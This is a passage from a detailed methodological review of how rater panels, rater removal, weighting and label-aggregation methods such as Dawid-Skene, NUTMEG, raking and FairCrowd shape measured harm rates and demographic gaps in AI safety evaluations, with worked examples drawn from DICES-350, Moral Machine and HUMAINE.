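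GroupAnno with Soft Dawid-Skene was hardly better than Soft Dawid-Skene without any fairness option, even though Ueda and colleagues had generated the ratings from the GroupAnno model. They found GroupAnno's estimates unstable. The model uses only the average of a rater's personal table and the group's table, so the data may not be enough to separate the two.

The other fairness test started from real answers on Moral Machine, a website where people choose which of two groups of characters an automated vehicle should save in an emergency. Ueda and colleagues selected 326 tasks in which the choice was between male and female characters. These tasks had 18,528 answers from 1,853 people (1,072 men and 781 women), and each task had equal numbers of answers from men and women.

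Men and women showed no systematic difference in these answers, so Ueda and colleagues added one artificially. With a probability called the flip rate, they changed a woman's answer to saving the female characters and a man's to saving the male characters. At a flip rate of 1, everyone saved their own gender. Ueda and colleagues then removed half of the women and tried to recover the vote shares of the balanced data.

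If men and women start with the same views, the flip rate equals the gap between their answers. Removing half of the women raises men's share of the answers from one half to about two thirds, so plain voting should overstate support for saving male characters by a sixth of the flip rate. The overstatement is almost 17 points when everyone saves their own gender, but 1.7 points when the gap is 10 points, which is about the size of the racial gap in DICES-350.

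Weighted majority voting had the smallest average error at every flip rate, followed by Soft Dawid-Skene with data splitting. Both had almost no bias towards either gender. Plain voting and Soft Dawid-Skene with the other fairness options had larger errors as the flip rate rose. The original Dawid-Skene model again had large errors with every fairness option.

Ueda and colleagues attribute the success of weighted voting to the sparse data. Each person gave ten answers on average, which is very few for estimating a personal error table. The definition of the truth probably helped too, because the target was a vote share and the unbalanced data still contained all the men's answers. Weighted voting therefore reproduced the men's half of the target exactly and could go wrong only on the women's half.

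Ueda and colleagues recommend Soft Dawid-Skene with data splitting for dense data and weighted majority voting for sparse data. This suggests weighted voting for most safety panels. When raters judge only five responses each, as in Ali and colleagues' data, their ratings give little information about each rater's accuracy. DICES-350 is dense, but its racial groups have 13 to 25 members, fewer than the smallest group in the simulations.

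These tests covered a single attribute with two values, used only artificial differences between groups, and included no safety ratings. Kohli's later test did use safety ratings, but it covered only the original Dawid-Skene model, without any fairness option. The evidence against using that model to estimate soft labels for harm is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for the soft version comes from simulations.

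### Dissent mistaken for error

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, group Dawid-Skene with other models that treat disagreement as noise around one hidden answer. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested what such models do to a minority's views. They simulated 150 raters, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five ratings. The two groups held opposite views on some items.

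As Ivey and colleagues raised the share of these items, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related models became less and less accurate about the minority's views but remained accurate about the majority's. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy could miss this, because the majority supplies most of the ratings.

The NUTMEG model infers a separate true answer for each group of raters. It assumes that raters either give their group's answer or spam, and it estimates how often each person spams. In simulations, it recovered most of the minority's views with little loss of accuracy on the majority's. Its estimates of raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model from 2013 that allows only one true answer per item.

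Ivey and colleagues also used NUTMEG to prepare real ratings of politeness and offensiveness for training classifiers. It helped the classifiers predict each group's politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness, which is closer to harm. One explanation they offer is that disagreement about offensiveness in that dataset did not follow demographic lines.

NUTMEG still gives each group only one answer per item. For the "lynching tree" conversation in DICES-350, NUTMEG would presumably record "safe" for White raters, although 36% of them called it unsafe, and "unsafe" for Black raters, although 30% of them did not. Like data splitting with Dawid-Skene, it captures disagreement between groups but not within them.

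### Removing raters from the DICES panel

Many teams deal with unreliable raters more simply, by deleting all their ratings before combining the rest. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people recruited for DICES-350, and their counts from before and after the removal show how it changed the makeup of the panel.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
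| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

Men were almost three times as likely as women to be removed. The evidence for a real gender difference is modest, because a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time even if gender were unrelated to removal, and the table compares three attributes, which makes a chance difference in one of them more likely. More men may have rushed the task, or some may have sincerely disagreed with the other raters.

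The second possibility matters because of how the team looked for unreliable raters. Homan and colleagues, whose data include this panel, describe three warning signs: disagreeing with other raters unusually often, repeatedly giving the same answer, and taking an unusually short or long time. The team then inspected suspicious raters' answers by hand and removed the raters who did not pass. This inspection partly protects honest dissenters, but how much depends on the inspectors' judgement.

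Men's share of the panel fell from 49.6% to 45.2%. That change alone would have little effect on the harm rate, because the remaining men and women said "unsafe" about equally often. Giving each man a weight of 1.11 and each woman 0.91 would make the shares equal, but it wouldn't recover the views of the men who left. If some left because they disagreed, the remaining men are closer to the panel's consensus than men in general, and giving them more weight adds to the error, as it does with untypical volunteers.

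There is also a strong case for cleaning, because a few careless raters can distort a harm rate more than a moderate demographic imbalance does. The 104 remaining raters called 33% of conversations unsafe. Adding 19 people who always answer "safe" would lower that rate to 28%, and adding 19 who always answer "unsafe" would raise it to 43%. Reweighting the racial groups to equal shares moved the panel's rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

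Speed and repetition are better grounds for removing a rater than disagreement is. The median time for one conversation was 120 seconds, and Aroyo and colleagues calculated how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. Someone who regularly answers 16 questions about a conversation in under 30 seconds is probably not reading it. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which people contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time, so even attentive raters add some noise. That noise is a reason to collect more ratings, but not necessarily to exclude anyone.

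Other evidence suggests that much disagreement does not come from carelessness. In HateXplain, raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examined posts that some raters labeled hateful and others labeled offensive. Most pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted substantially the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had noticed the same language but judged its severity differently.

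For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters reviewed their disagreements and classified the causes. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation. Asking raters to explain their disagreements takes time, but it can distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion, which vote counts can't do.

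### How well filters find careless raters

DICES-350 also allows a direct test of automatic filters, because the public data include the raters the DICES team removed. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only this one and a survey of crowdworkers suitable. They ranked the raters with MACE, with average pairwise agreement, and with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others but allows for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters one by one and checked whether the DICES team had flagged them.

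A filter that removed no one would classify 85% of the DICES raters correctly, since 104 of the 123 were acceptable. MACE and pairwise agreement improved on that only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2% to 4%, or two to five people. CrowdTruth soon fell below 85%. As the filters removed more people, the average ratings moved further from those of the acceptable raters. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that such filters should remove less than 5% of a panel.

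The filters did poorly because most of the flagged raters answered much like everyone else. The flagged raters who did differ tended to give nearly the same answer every time. A person who always answers "safe" on DICES-350 agrees with about 60% of all ratings, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a thoughtful dissenter. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated raters who always gave the most common answer, MACE identified all of them on DICES, but the two agreement-based filters failed. All three worked well on simulated raters who answered at random.

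Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the DICES team's flags are not a perfect standard. The team treated unusual disagreement as one warning sign, so some flagged raters may have been sincere. Using disagreement this way should have made agreement-based filters look better than they are, but they still performed badly.

Some teams remove many more people than Fleisig and colleagues advise. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) marks workers as spammers if their agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. If agreement scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of workers are more than one standard deviation below the average, even if everyone is trying. A small group with unusual views could lose most of its members this way.

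Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence that does not depend on raters' opinions, such as how long they take, their record on earlier jobs, and their answers to test questions with unambiguous answers. For example, a safety panel could be asked to rate a chatbot's correct reply to a question about the weather. A rater who calls that reply unsafe is unlikely to be expressing a minority view about harm.

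## Small panels, small groups and many attributes

Weighting makes a panel's result less precise, because the result depends more on the few raters from underrepresented groups. Survey researchers express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision. The statistician Leslie Kish published the usual formula in 1965:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

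*weightflow* (2026), which describes a program for weighting surveys, gives an equivalent formula, the number of people divided by Kish's "design effect".

Suppose 80 of 100 raters come from group A and 10 each from groups B and C, and the weights make each group count for a third of the result. Each group A rater then has a weight of 0.42 and every other rater a weight of 3.33. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 236, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 236, or about 42. The margin of error is 54% wider than for 100 equally weighted raters.

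When everyone in a group has the same weight, the formula becomes:

effective sample size = 1 / sum over groups of (target share² / number of raters in the group)

The 80 raters in group A add only 0.0014 to this sum, while groups B and C add 0.0111 each. Recruiting another 80 raters from group A would therefore raise the effective sample size only from 42 to 44. Recruiting ten more from each of groups B and C would raise it to 80.

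Weighting a small panel can make its measured harm rate less accurate. The hypothetical DICES panel with 80% White raters had the same 80/10/10 split, and weighting its three groups equally raised its average harm rate from 30.3% to 33.9%. Suppose that 33.9% is correct and that raters' personal rates have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 raters, the typical error, counting both bias and chance, is 4.4 points without weights and 3.8 with them. With 20 raters, it is 6.7 points without weights and 8.6 with them. Weighting starts to reduce the typical error at about 65 raters.

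An evaluator can also compromise by capping the weights. With a cap of 2, each A rater has a weight of 0.75, and the groups have 60%, 20% and 20% of the total weight. The harm rate is then 31.8%, a little over two fifths of the way from the unweighted figure to the fully weighted one, but the effective sample size is 80.

Kish's formula is only a rule of thumb. *balance* (2023), which describes another survey-weighting program, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the answers. But evaluators usually weight a harm panel because they expect its groups to answer differently. If half of group A and 90% of groups B and C call an item unsafe, the weighted share has a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with the 6.5 that Kish's formula implies. The formula overstates the error here because the heavily weighted groups are nearly unanimous.

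### Items that a group never rated

With only a few raters per item, many items have no rating from a small group. If an evaluator draws five raters at random for each item, the chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 10% of the pool is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Raters per item | Group with 5% of the pool is absent | Group with 10% is absent | Group with 20% is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
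| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |

In a pool split 80/10/10, only 15% of items would have a rating from all three groups.

Item-by-item weighting fails when an item's raters don't include every group in the target population. Suppose the target is half group A and half group B, but all five of an item's raters come from A. The formula that Ueda and colleagues use gives each rater a weight of 0.5. If all five call the item unsafe, its soft label is 50% unsafe and 0% safe, and the remaining 50% is missing because no one from B rated the item. Rescaling the label to add up to 100% makes it reflect only group A's opinion.

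Across a dataset, rescaling undoes most of the correction. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the pool and has a group rate of 30%, while group B makes up 10% and has a rate of 50%. With equal target shares, the correct harm rate is 40%, and the unweighted rate is 32%. Item-by-item weighting with rescaling gives 34.1%, because 59% of the items have no rater from B.

The evaluator could instead calculate one set of weights for the whole dataset. Each A rating would have a weight of 0.56 and each B rating a weight of 5, and the weighted share of unsafe ratings across all items would average 40%. This is the same as calculating each group's rate from all its ratings and averaging those rates using the target shares as weights. It assumes that the groups rated comparable items, which random assignment ensures on average. The evaluator also has to pool the ratings across items, because calculating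 a weighted share for each item and then averaging those shares would give only 36%.

Dataset-wide weights correct the average harm rate but not the verdicts on individual items. An item with no B raters still gets group A's verdict. On an item with four A raters and one B rater, the B rater has 69% of the weight. The verdict harm rate is therefore unreliable even when the average harm rate is right.

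Merging small groups leaves fewer items without a rater from the group. Two groups that each make up 10% of the pool are both absent from only 33% of items. The merged rate is correct if the two groups rate alike, or if their proportions on the panel match the target population. Suppose each group should have 10% of the weight, their harm rates are 50% and 30%, and the panel has three times as many raters from the stricter group. The merged rate is then 45% instead of 40%, which raises the overall harm rate by one point. Merging can also hide disagreements, as with the "lynching tree" conversation.

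Chen and Lee had sparse ratings, so they trained a model to predict the missing ones, which also let them test decisions by panels of three to twenty people. The model estimated the probability that each respondent would remove each comment, using the comment's text, its toxicity rating, the respondent's demographics and a learned profile of that respondent. When panels of five moderators decided by majority vote, lesbian, gay and bisexual users remained less protected than others until about 70% of the moderators were lesbian, gay or bisexual. Black users remained less protected than White users until about 60% of the moderators were Black. These thresholds rest mostly on predicted judgements, and the model has little data on how small groups differ.

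Chen and Lee excluded nonbinary respondents, about 1% of the sample, because there were too few for the simulations. Excluding a group sets its weight to zero. If the evaluator can still choose the raters, a simpler remedy is to reserve a place on every item for each group they plan to weight.

### Matching several attributes by raking

Balancing a panel on several attributes at once soon produces more combinations, or cells, than its raters can fill. Five racial groups, three age groups and two genders make 30 cells, so the 104 raters in DICES-350 average about 3.5 per cell. Adding four levels of education would make 120 cells, more than there are raters.

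Raking avoids this because it matches only the totals for each attribute. The table shows the steps for a panel of 100 when the target is half women and half men, and half under 40 and half 40 or older.

| | Panel | After matching gender | After matching age | After repeated cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 40 | 33.3 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Women 40 and over | 20 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
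| Men under 40 | 30 | 37.5 | 26.5 | 27.5 |
| Men 40 and over | 10 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 22.5 |

Matching gender multiplies the women's weights by 50/60 and the men's by 50/40. People under 40 then have 70.8% of the total weight, so matching age multiplies their weights by 50/70.8 and the older raters' by 50/29.2. This raises women's share to 52.1%. Repeating the two steps makes smaller and smaller changes until gender and age are both split 50/50. The final weights give an effective sample size of 79.

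If the population has 25% in each of the four cells, raking has still given women under 40 and older men too little weight. This causes no error if the gap between women's and men's harm ratings is the same at every age. If women under 40 call 50% of items unsafe and the other three cells call 30% unsafe, the correct rate is 35%, but raking gives 34.5%. The error would be larger with stronger interactions, such as those between race and gender in the DICES multilevel models, or with a panel whose cells are further from the population's.

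### How small groups borrow strength

Multilevel regression with post-stratification can produce an estimate for every cell, even an empty one. Pollsters use it to estimate opinion in single constituencies from a national survey. On a harm panel it would have three steps:

1. Fit a multilevel model that predicts ratings from the raters' attributes, as in the DICES analyses. The model estimates an effect for each group and how widely such effects vary.
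2. Use the model to predict the harm rate for every cell. The prediction for older Asian women combines what the model has learned from older raters, Asian raters and women.
3. Multiply each cell's predicted rate by its share of the target population, and add up the results.

The second step needs the model, and the third needs population figures for each cell, which raking does not.

Small groups borrow strength from others because the model pulls their estimates towards the average. With a single attribute, the estimate is roughly

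estimated group rate = k × group's own rate + (1 − k) × overall rate

k = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance between raters / number of raters in the group)

Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points among the groups' true rates and 25 points among raters within a group. For a group of 80 raters, k is 0.76, so the estimate stays close to the group's own rate. For a group of ten, k is only 0.29. If those ten raters call 40% of items unsafe and the overall rate is 30%, the model's estimate for their group is 32.9%.

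This reduces the typical error for groups of ten from 7.9 points to 4.2, because extreme rates in such small groups are usually partly due to chance. But if the group's true rate is 40%, the estimate will be 7.1 points too low on average. If that group had a third of the total weight, this error would lower the overall harm rate by 2.4 points. The method is therefore most biased for small groups with unusual views, which are often the groups evaluators want to hear from. Publishing the groups' unadjusted rates alongside the estimates would let readers see how much the model changed them.

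When a panel has no raters with a particular combination of attributes, the estimate for that group depends entirely on the model's assumptions. For example, if women are stricter in general, a model that only adds up separate effects of race and gender would predict that East Asian women are stricter than East Asian men. In DICES, East Asian women were less strict than East Asian men.

### HUMAINE

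In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used a version of this method on a far larger scale. In their project, HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, overall and on each of four qualities.

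The participants came from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Crossing those attributes within each country would have made 96 cells. Instead, the statistical model gives each language model a general skill score and adds separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. It shrinks these adjustments towards zero, then averages them with census weights. Neither country's census records party affiliation, so the political weights must come from another source.

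HUMAINE averages the adjustments before converting them into win rates, which is simpler than predicting each cell's win rate but can exaggerate a lead. Suppose half the population prefers model A 95% of the time and the other half 27%. The average is 61%, but averaging on the statistical model's internal scale first gives 73% if ties are left out. The error is much smaller when groups differ only slightly, as they seem to in this study.

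Rankings varied most by age. A language model's rank differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places in age groups, 1.5 in political groups and 1.3 in ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants declared a tie for overall winner 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

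Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% for overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in safety. The second explanation is plausible, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to reveal these differences, and the provocations in DICES are an example.

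HUMAINE measures which model people prefer, not how often a model causes harm, so the age gaps it found cannot be applied to harm rates. Its authors work for Prolific, which supplies raters and recruited the participants for this study. The company benefits if developers believe they need large, demographically balanced panels. Census weights also do not correct for volunteers who are untypical of their demographic groups.

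Prolific's later results on demographic sampling are mixed. *The State of HUMAINE*, with data up to June 2026 on 51 models, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. But country still affected the rankings. DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus models ranked higher in Britain.

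Harm rates can differ by more than ten percentage points between groups even when group membership explains little of the variance in single ratings. In DICES-350, Asian raters called 39.1% of conversations unsafe and White raters 28.7%. If a panel were split evenly between two groups with those rates, group membership would explain only about 1.2% of the variance in single ratings, so it would barely help predict how one person will rate one conversation.

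### Many ratings from the same few people

Collecting more ratings from the same raters does not make up for a small panel. Suppose 100 people each rate 350 conversations, giving 35,000 ratings, and the average harm rate is about a third. If the ratings are treated as independent, the standard error of that average is 0.25 percentage points. But if raters' personal rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of raters alone produces a standard error of 2.5 points, ten times as large. A strict rater is strict on all 350 conversations, so adding conversations does not average out that strictness. Survey statisticians call this clustering, and CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* lists it separately from weighting as a source of lost precision. Evaluators therefore have to apply Kish's weighting formula to the number of raters rather than the number of ratings.

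*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how ignoring this affects comparisons between models. As in Pandita and Homan's simulation, one artificial model matched the raters' answers and a second gave random answers 30% of the time, but this study built both by resampling real ratings.

One analysis of DICES-350 compared two models, either keeping the same raters for all items or drawing new ones for each item, as if nobody had rated more than one. With 5,000 ratings and majority verdicts, the p-value was 0.045 with the same raters and 0.019 with new ones, so ignoring the repeated raters made the result look more certain than it was. When only 20% of the second model's answers were random, the difference in accuracy was not significant with the same raters even at 50,000 ratings, but it was significant with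 new raters at 25,000.

The effect was larger for a set of social media comments in which the same people had rated batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues had to draw large simulated panels from a limited number of real raters, so the exact numbers are uncertain. They did not test weighted panels or demographic groups. Weighting would probably further increase the number of ratings needed, because it reduces the effective number of raters.

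### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget, an evaluator has to choose between more items and more ratings of each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice with five datasets, assuming independent ratings. When models were compared on full vote shares, more than ten raters per item usually worked best for detecting a difference. When they were compared on accuracy against the majority verdict, more items were usually better. On the social media comments, detecting a difference took 1,000 ratings using vote shares, at 120 per comment, and 2,500 using accuracy, at one per comment. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

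*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more repeatable. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the ranking study compared only one rating with two, and the best design depends on what the evaluator measures.

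For an average harm rate, the main sources of chance error are the choice of items and the choice of raters:

variance of the rate ≈ item variance / items + rater variance / raters + remaining variance / ratings

The table assumes standard deviations of 20 points between items and 25 between raters, with an overall harm rate of about a third.

| Design | Ratings | Standard error of the harm rate |
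|---|---|---|
| 100 raters each judge the same 350 items | 35,000 | 2.7 points |
| 50 raters each judge the same 100 items | 5,000 | 4.1 points |
| 500 raters each judge 10 of 1,000 items | 5,000 | 1.4 points |

The design with 500 raters has half the error of the largest design and uses a seventh as many ratings. But it has only five ratings per item, so a group that makes up 10% of the pool would be absent from 59% of items if raters are assigned at random. It suits an evaluator who needs only the average harm rate and can use dataset-wide weights. An evaluator who needs a balanced verdict on each item has to collect more ratings per item or reserve places for small groups.

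### Whether diversity makes panels more reliable

A simulation with the DICES-350 ratings seems to offer another reason for mixed panels. The researchers drew teams of three to ten people in 12 combinations of size and racial mix, and repeated the draw 500 times. Average reliability was 62.2% for teams of three, 65.8% for teams of six and 70.3% for teams of ten. Team diversity also correlated with reliability (0.579), and the researchers concluded that diversity improves reliability.

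The simulation cannot support that conclusion, because the more diverse teams also tended to be larger. If team size had a correlation of 0.9 with reliability and 0.6 with diversity, diversity would have a correlation of 0.54 with reliability even if it had no effect of its own. That is close to the reported figure. A fair test would compare teams of the same size, such as nine people from one group and three people from each of three groups.

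The results allow only a very limited comparison of this kind. A team of eight with three Asian raters, two White raters and three others had a reliability of 70.1%, compared with an average of 69.0% for teams of eight. That 1.1-point advantage is small next to the 8.1-point difference between teams of three and teams of ten.

The evidence for the correlation is also weaker than it appears. With 12 teams, a correlation of 0.579 has a p-value of about 0.048, but the researchers report one below 0.01. They probably counted each team four times, once for each conversation topic, which would treat repeated results from the same team as independent.

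The meaning of "reliability" is also unclear, because the researchers describe it as a combination of agreement between pairs of raters and a majority vote but give no formula. Average agreement between pairs should not rise just because a team is larger. If the figures instead measured the consistency of the team's average rating, the standard formula would predict a rise from 62.2% with three raters to about 85% with ten.

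A balanced racial mix could make results slightly more repeatable by preventing chance differences in how many raters come from each group. In DICES-350, the differences between the three racial groupings' rates account for only about 2% of the variance between raters, assuming personal rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, so nearly all the chance variation would remain. The larger benefit of a diverse panel is that it includes people whose ratings the evaluator needs to represent the target population.

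## Harm rates for content about different groups

A panel's ratings can show a demographic parity gap even when the panel matches its target population. This gap is the absolute difference between the unsafe rates for content about two groups. If the panel rates 30% of a chatbot's answers about northerners and 35% of its answers about southerners as unsafe, the gap is 5 percentage points. Average harm rates and verdict harm rates can give different gaps.

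### Why balancing the raters may not close the gap

For average harm rates, the effect of reweighting follows from each rater group's own gap, with its sign kept:

panel's gap = sum over rater groups of (weight × rater group's gap)

Suppose younger raters call 30% of answers about southerners and 25% of answers about northerners unsafe, while older raters call 40% and 35% unsafe. The gap is 5 points in both age groups, so it stays the same for any mix of ages, although giving older raters more weight raises both harm rates.

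Balancing a rater panel helps when its groups have opposite gaps in how often they object to content about different groups. Suppose northern raters object to answers about northerners 10 points more often than to answers about southerners, and southern raters do the reverse. A panel with 70% northern raters and 30% southern raters will object to answers about northerners 4 points more often, and weighting the two rater groups equally removes this gap. Some raters react more strongly to content about their own group. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research in which women were more likely than men to label a possibly gender-related post as sexist, and a similar finding for racist posts.

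Balancing cannot close a gap that comes from the content itself. In an example from Singer and colleagues, a rater flags 80% of items that have a certain feature, such as an insult, and 20% of items that lack it, whichever group the item is about. If three quarters of the items about one group have the feature and a quarter of those about the other do, the rater flags 65% of the first and 35% of the second, a gap of 30 points.

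### What majority voting does to a gap

Singer and colleagues assume that every item has a true label and that each rater independently gives that label with some probability, which may depend on the item's content and the group it is about. They prove that the majority's gap differs from the gap in the true labels by at most the sum of the majority's error rates on the two kinds of content. With nine raters who are each 80% accurate, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time, so its gap is within 4 points of the true one. As the panel grows, this error shrinks exponentially and the majority's gap converges to the true gap, which may not be zero.

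The convergence proof in effect requires the raters' average accuracy to be above 50%, even on pessimistic assumptions about the weaker raters. If the good raters are at least 90% accurate and the others might always be wrong, more than 56% of the panel must be good. If the good raters are only 60% accurate, that share rises to 83%.

The condition has to hold for content about both groups, and it fails if most raters mistake one group's harmless dialect phrases for insults. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites research in which raters were less likely to find text in African-American English offensive after learning that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Telling raters this might therefore reduce a gap in measured harm rates that reweighting uninformed raters would not.

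Singer and colleagues also analyze an ideal method that uses each rater's known accuracy. It requires only raters whose answers are not pure noise, because it can reverse the votes of people who are usually wrong. Evaluators rarely have the true labels needed to measure that accuracy.

With small panels, majority voting can enlarge a gap that the raters share. Suppose nine independent raters each flag 30% of answers about northerners and 35% of answers about southerners. The chance that at least five of them flag an answer is 9.9% for northerners and 17.2% for southerners, so the gap grows from 5 points to 7.3. The last column of the table gives the results for individual rates of 47.5% and 52.5%.

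| Raters | Northerners (30% individually) | Southerners (35% individually) | Gap | Gap if individual rates are 47.5% and 52.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 35.0% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 21.6% | 28.2% | 6.6 points | 7.5 points |
| 9 | 9.9% | 17.2% | 7.3 points | 12.3 points |
| 25 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 4.3 points | 19.9 points |
| 101 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 38.6 points |

When both individual rates are below 50%, the gap grows at first as raters are added and then disappears, because the majority of a large panel flags almost nothing. When the rates are on opposite sides of 50%, the gap keeps growing towards 100 percentage points. The ratio can rise even while the gap narrows. With 25 raters, the majority flags answers about southerners about 3.5 times as often as answers about northerners, compared with 1.2 times for a single rater.

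Singer and colleagues derive an upper limit for the majority's gap on a small panel:

majority's gap ≤ 0.4688 × sum of the raters' gaps / √V

V is the smaller of two totals, one for each kind of content, found by multiplying each rater's flag rate by one minus that rate and adding up the results. For the nine raters, V is 1.89 and the limit is about 15 points, twice the actual gap. The limit grows with the square root of the panel's size, and Singer and colleagues conclude that majority voting accumulates bias in small crowds. The table shows that this can happen, but a higher limit does not prove that the gap is larger. Going from nine raters to 25 raises the limit to about 26 points, while the actual gap falls to 4.3.

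The table and the proof of this limit treat all items about a group as equally likely to be flagged, but real items vary. If raters all flagged the same 30% of answers about northerners and the same 35% about southerners, the gap under majority voting would be 5 points for any number of raters. Real panels fall between these two cases, so an evaluator needs the item-level votes to tell how much majority voting has changed a gap. The average harm rate doesn't have this problem, because its expected gap is 5 points in every row of the first example.

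In simulations with 3 to 40 mostly competent raters, the gap between groups under majority voting converged to the true gap. It did not converge when most raters were wrong more often than right. Singer and colleagues also report that majority voting amplified bias with fewer than 15 raters, but the simulation is weak evidence for that. Half the items about each group were truly positive. If raters were equally accurate on positive and negative items, as the theory assumes, each rater flagged about half the content about each group, so there was no gap to amplify. The gaps on small panels probably came from chance and, with even numbers of raters, from the rule that counts ties as positive.

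### Moving the cut-off with FairCrowd

FairCrowd, the method that Singer and colleagues propose, closes a gap after the votes are in. It starts from an estimated probability that each item is positive, which for majority voting is simply the vote share. It then raises the cut-off for one group's content and lowers it for the other's:

cut-off = 50% ± shift / (2 × share of items about that group)

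The evaluator sets a limit on the gap, and the method searches for the smallest shift that meets it. If the gap is already within the limit, nothing changes. In theory, the resulting rule makes the fewest errors of any rule that meets the limit, provided the estimated probabilities are correct.

Vote shares from a small panel take only a few values, so moving the cut-off past one of them can change too many verdicts at once. FairCrowd therefore sets the verdicts on some borderline items at random. In the nine-rater example, suppose half the answers are about each group and the limit is 5 points. The method would keep about 81% of the "unsafe" verdicts on answers about southerners that had exactly five votes, and change the rest to "safe". The unsafe rate for southerners would fall from 17.2% to 14.9%, and the verdict harm rate for all answers from 13.5% to 12.4%. Two answers about southerners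 with five votes each could then get different verdicts, while every answer about northerners with five votes would stay "unsafe".

Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on two well-known collections of crowd judgements, among others. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, and the ranges below cover all the methods they compared.

| | Jigsaw Toxicity | Crowd Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,000 online comments | 1,000 criminal defendants |
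| Raters' task | Judge whether the comment is toxic | Predict whether the defendant will reoffend within two years |
| Groups compared | Comments that mention a discriminated group, and all others | Black defendants, and all others |
| Limits on the gap | 1 to 8 points | 1 to 20 points |
| Approximate range of F1 | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.72 |

FairCrowd generally kept the gap within the limit. It was more accurate than an older method that flips verdicts without using the vote shares, especially when the limit was strict. On Crowd Judgement, majority voting with FairCrowd had about the same F1 score at every limit, so closing the gap barely reduced accuracy there. FairCrowd took less than two seconds on Jigsaw, while FairTD, an earlier method that estimates each rater's bias, had not finished after 30 hours.

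The high scores on Jigsaw are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because Jigsaw's toxicity labels come from the crowd's own votes. A method that stays close to those votes will score well even if the crowd is biased. Crowd Judgement has a separate outcome to compare with, but predicting a crime is a different task from judging harm. Neither test shows that the adjusted verdicts are closer to what the people described in the comments would consider harmful.

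### When the content really is more harmful

Equal measured harm rates are the wrong goal if a model produces more harmful content about one group. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers about southerners are harmful and 2% of its answers about northerners are. A panel that judged every answer correctly would find a gap of 8 percentage points. Forcing the gap down to 1 point would require wrong verdicts and hide a problem that a safety evaluation should detect.

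Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the true labels may differ between groups, but they argue that those labels may be unfair too. They chose demographic parity because it is widely used and relatively robust to bias from context, and because evaluators can calculate it without the true labels. The last reason matters in practice because harm ratings rarely come with a reference that everyone accepts. But because parity ignores the true labels, it can't show whether a gap comes from a prejudiced panel or from a model that treats one group worse.

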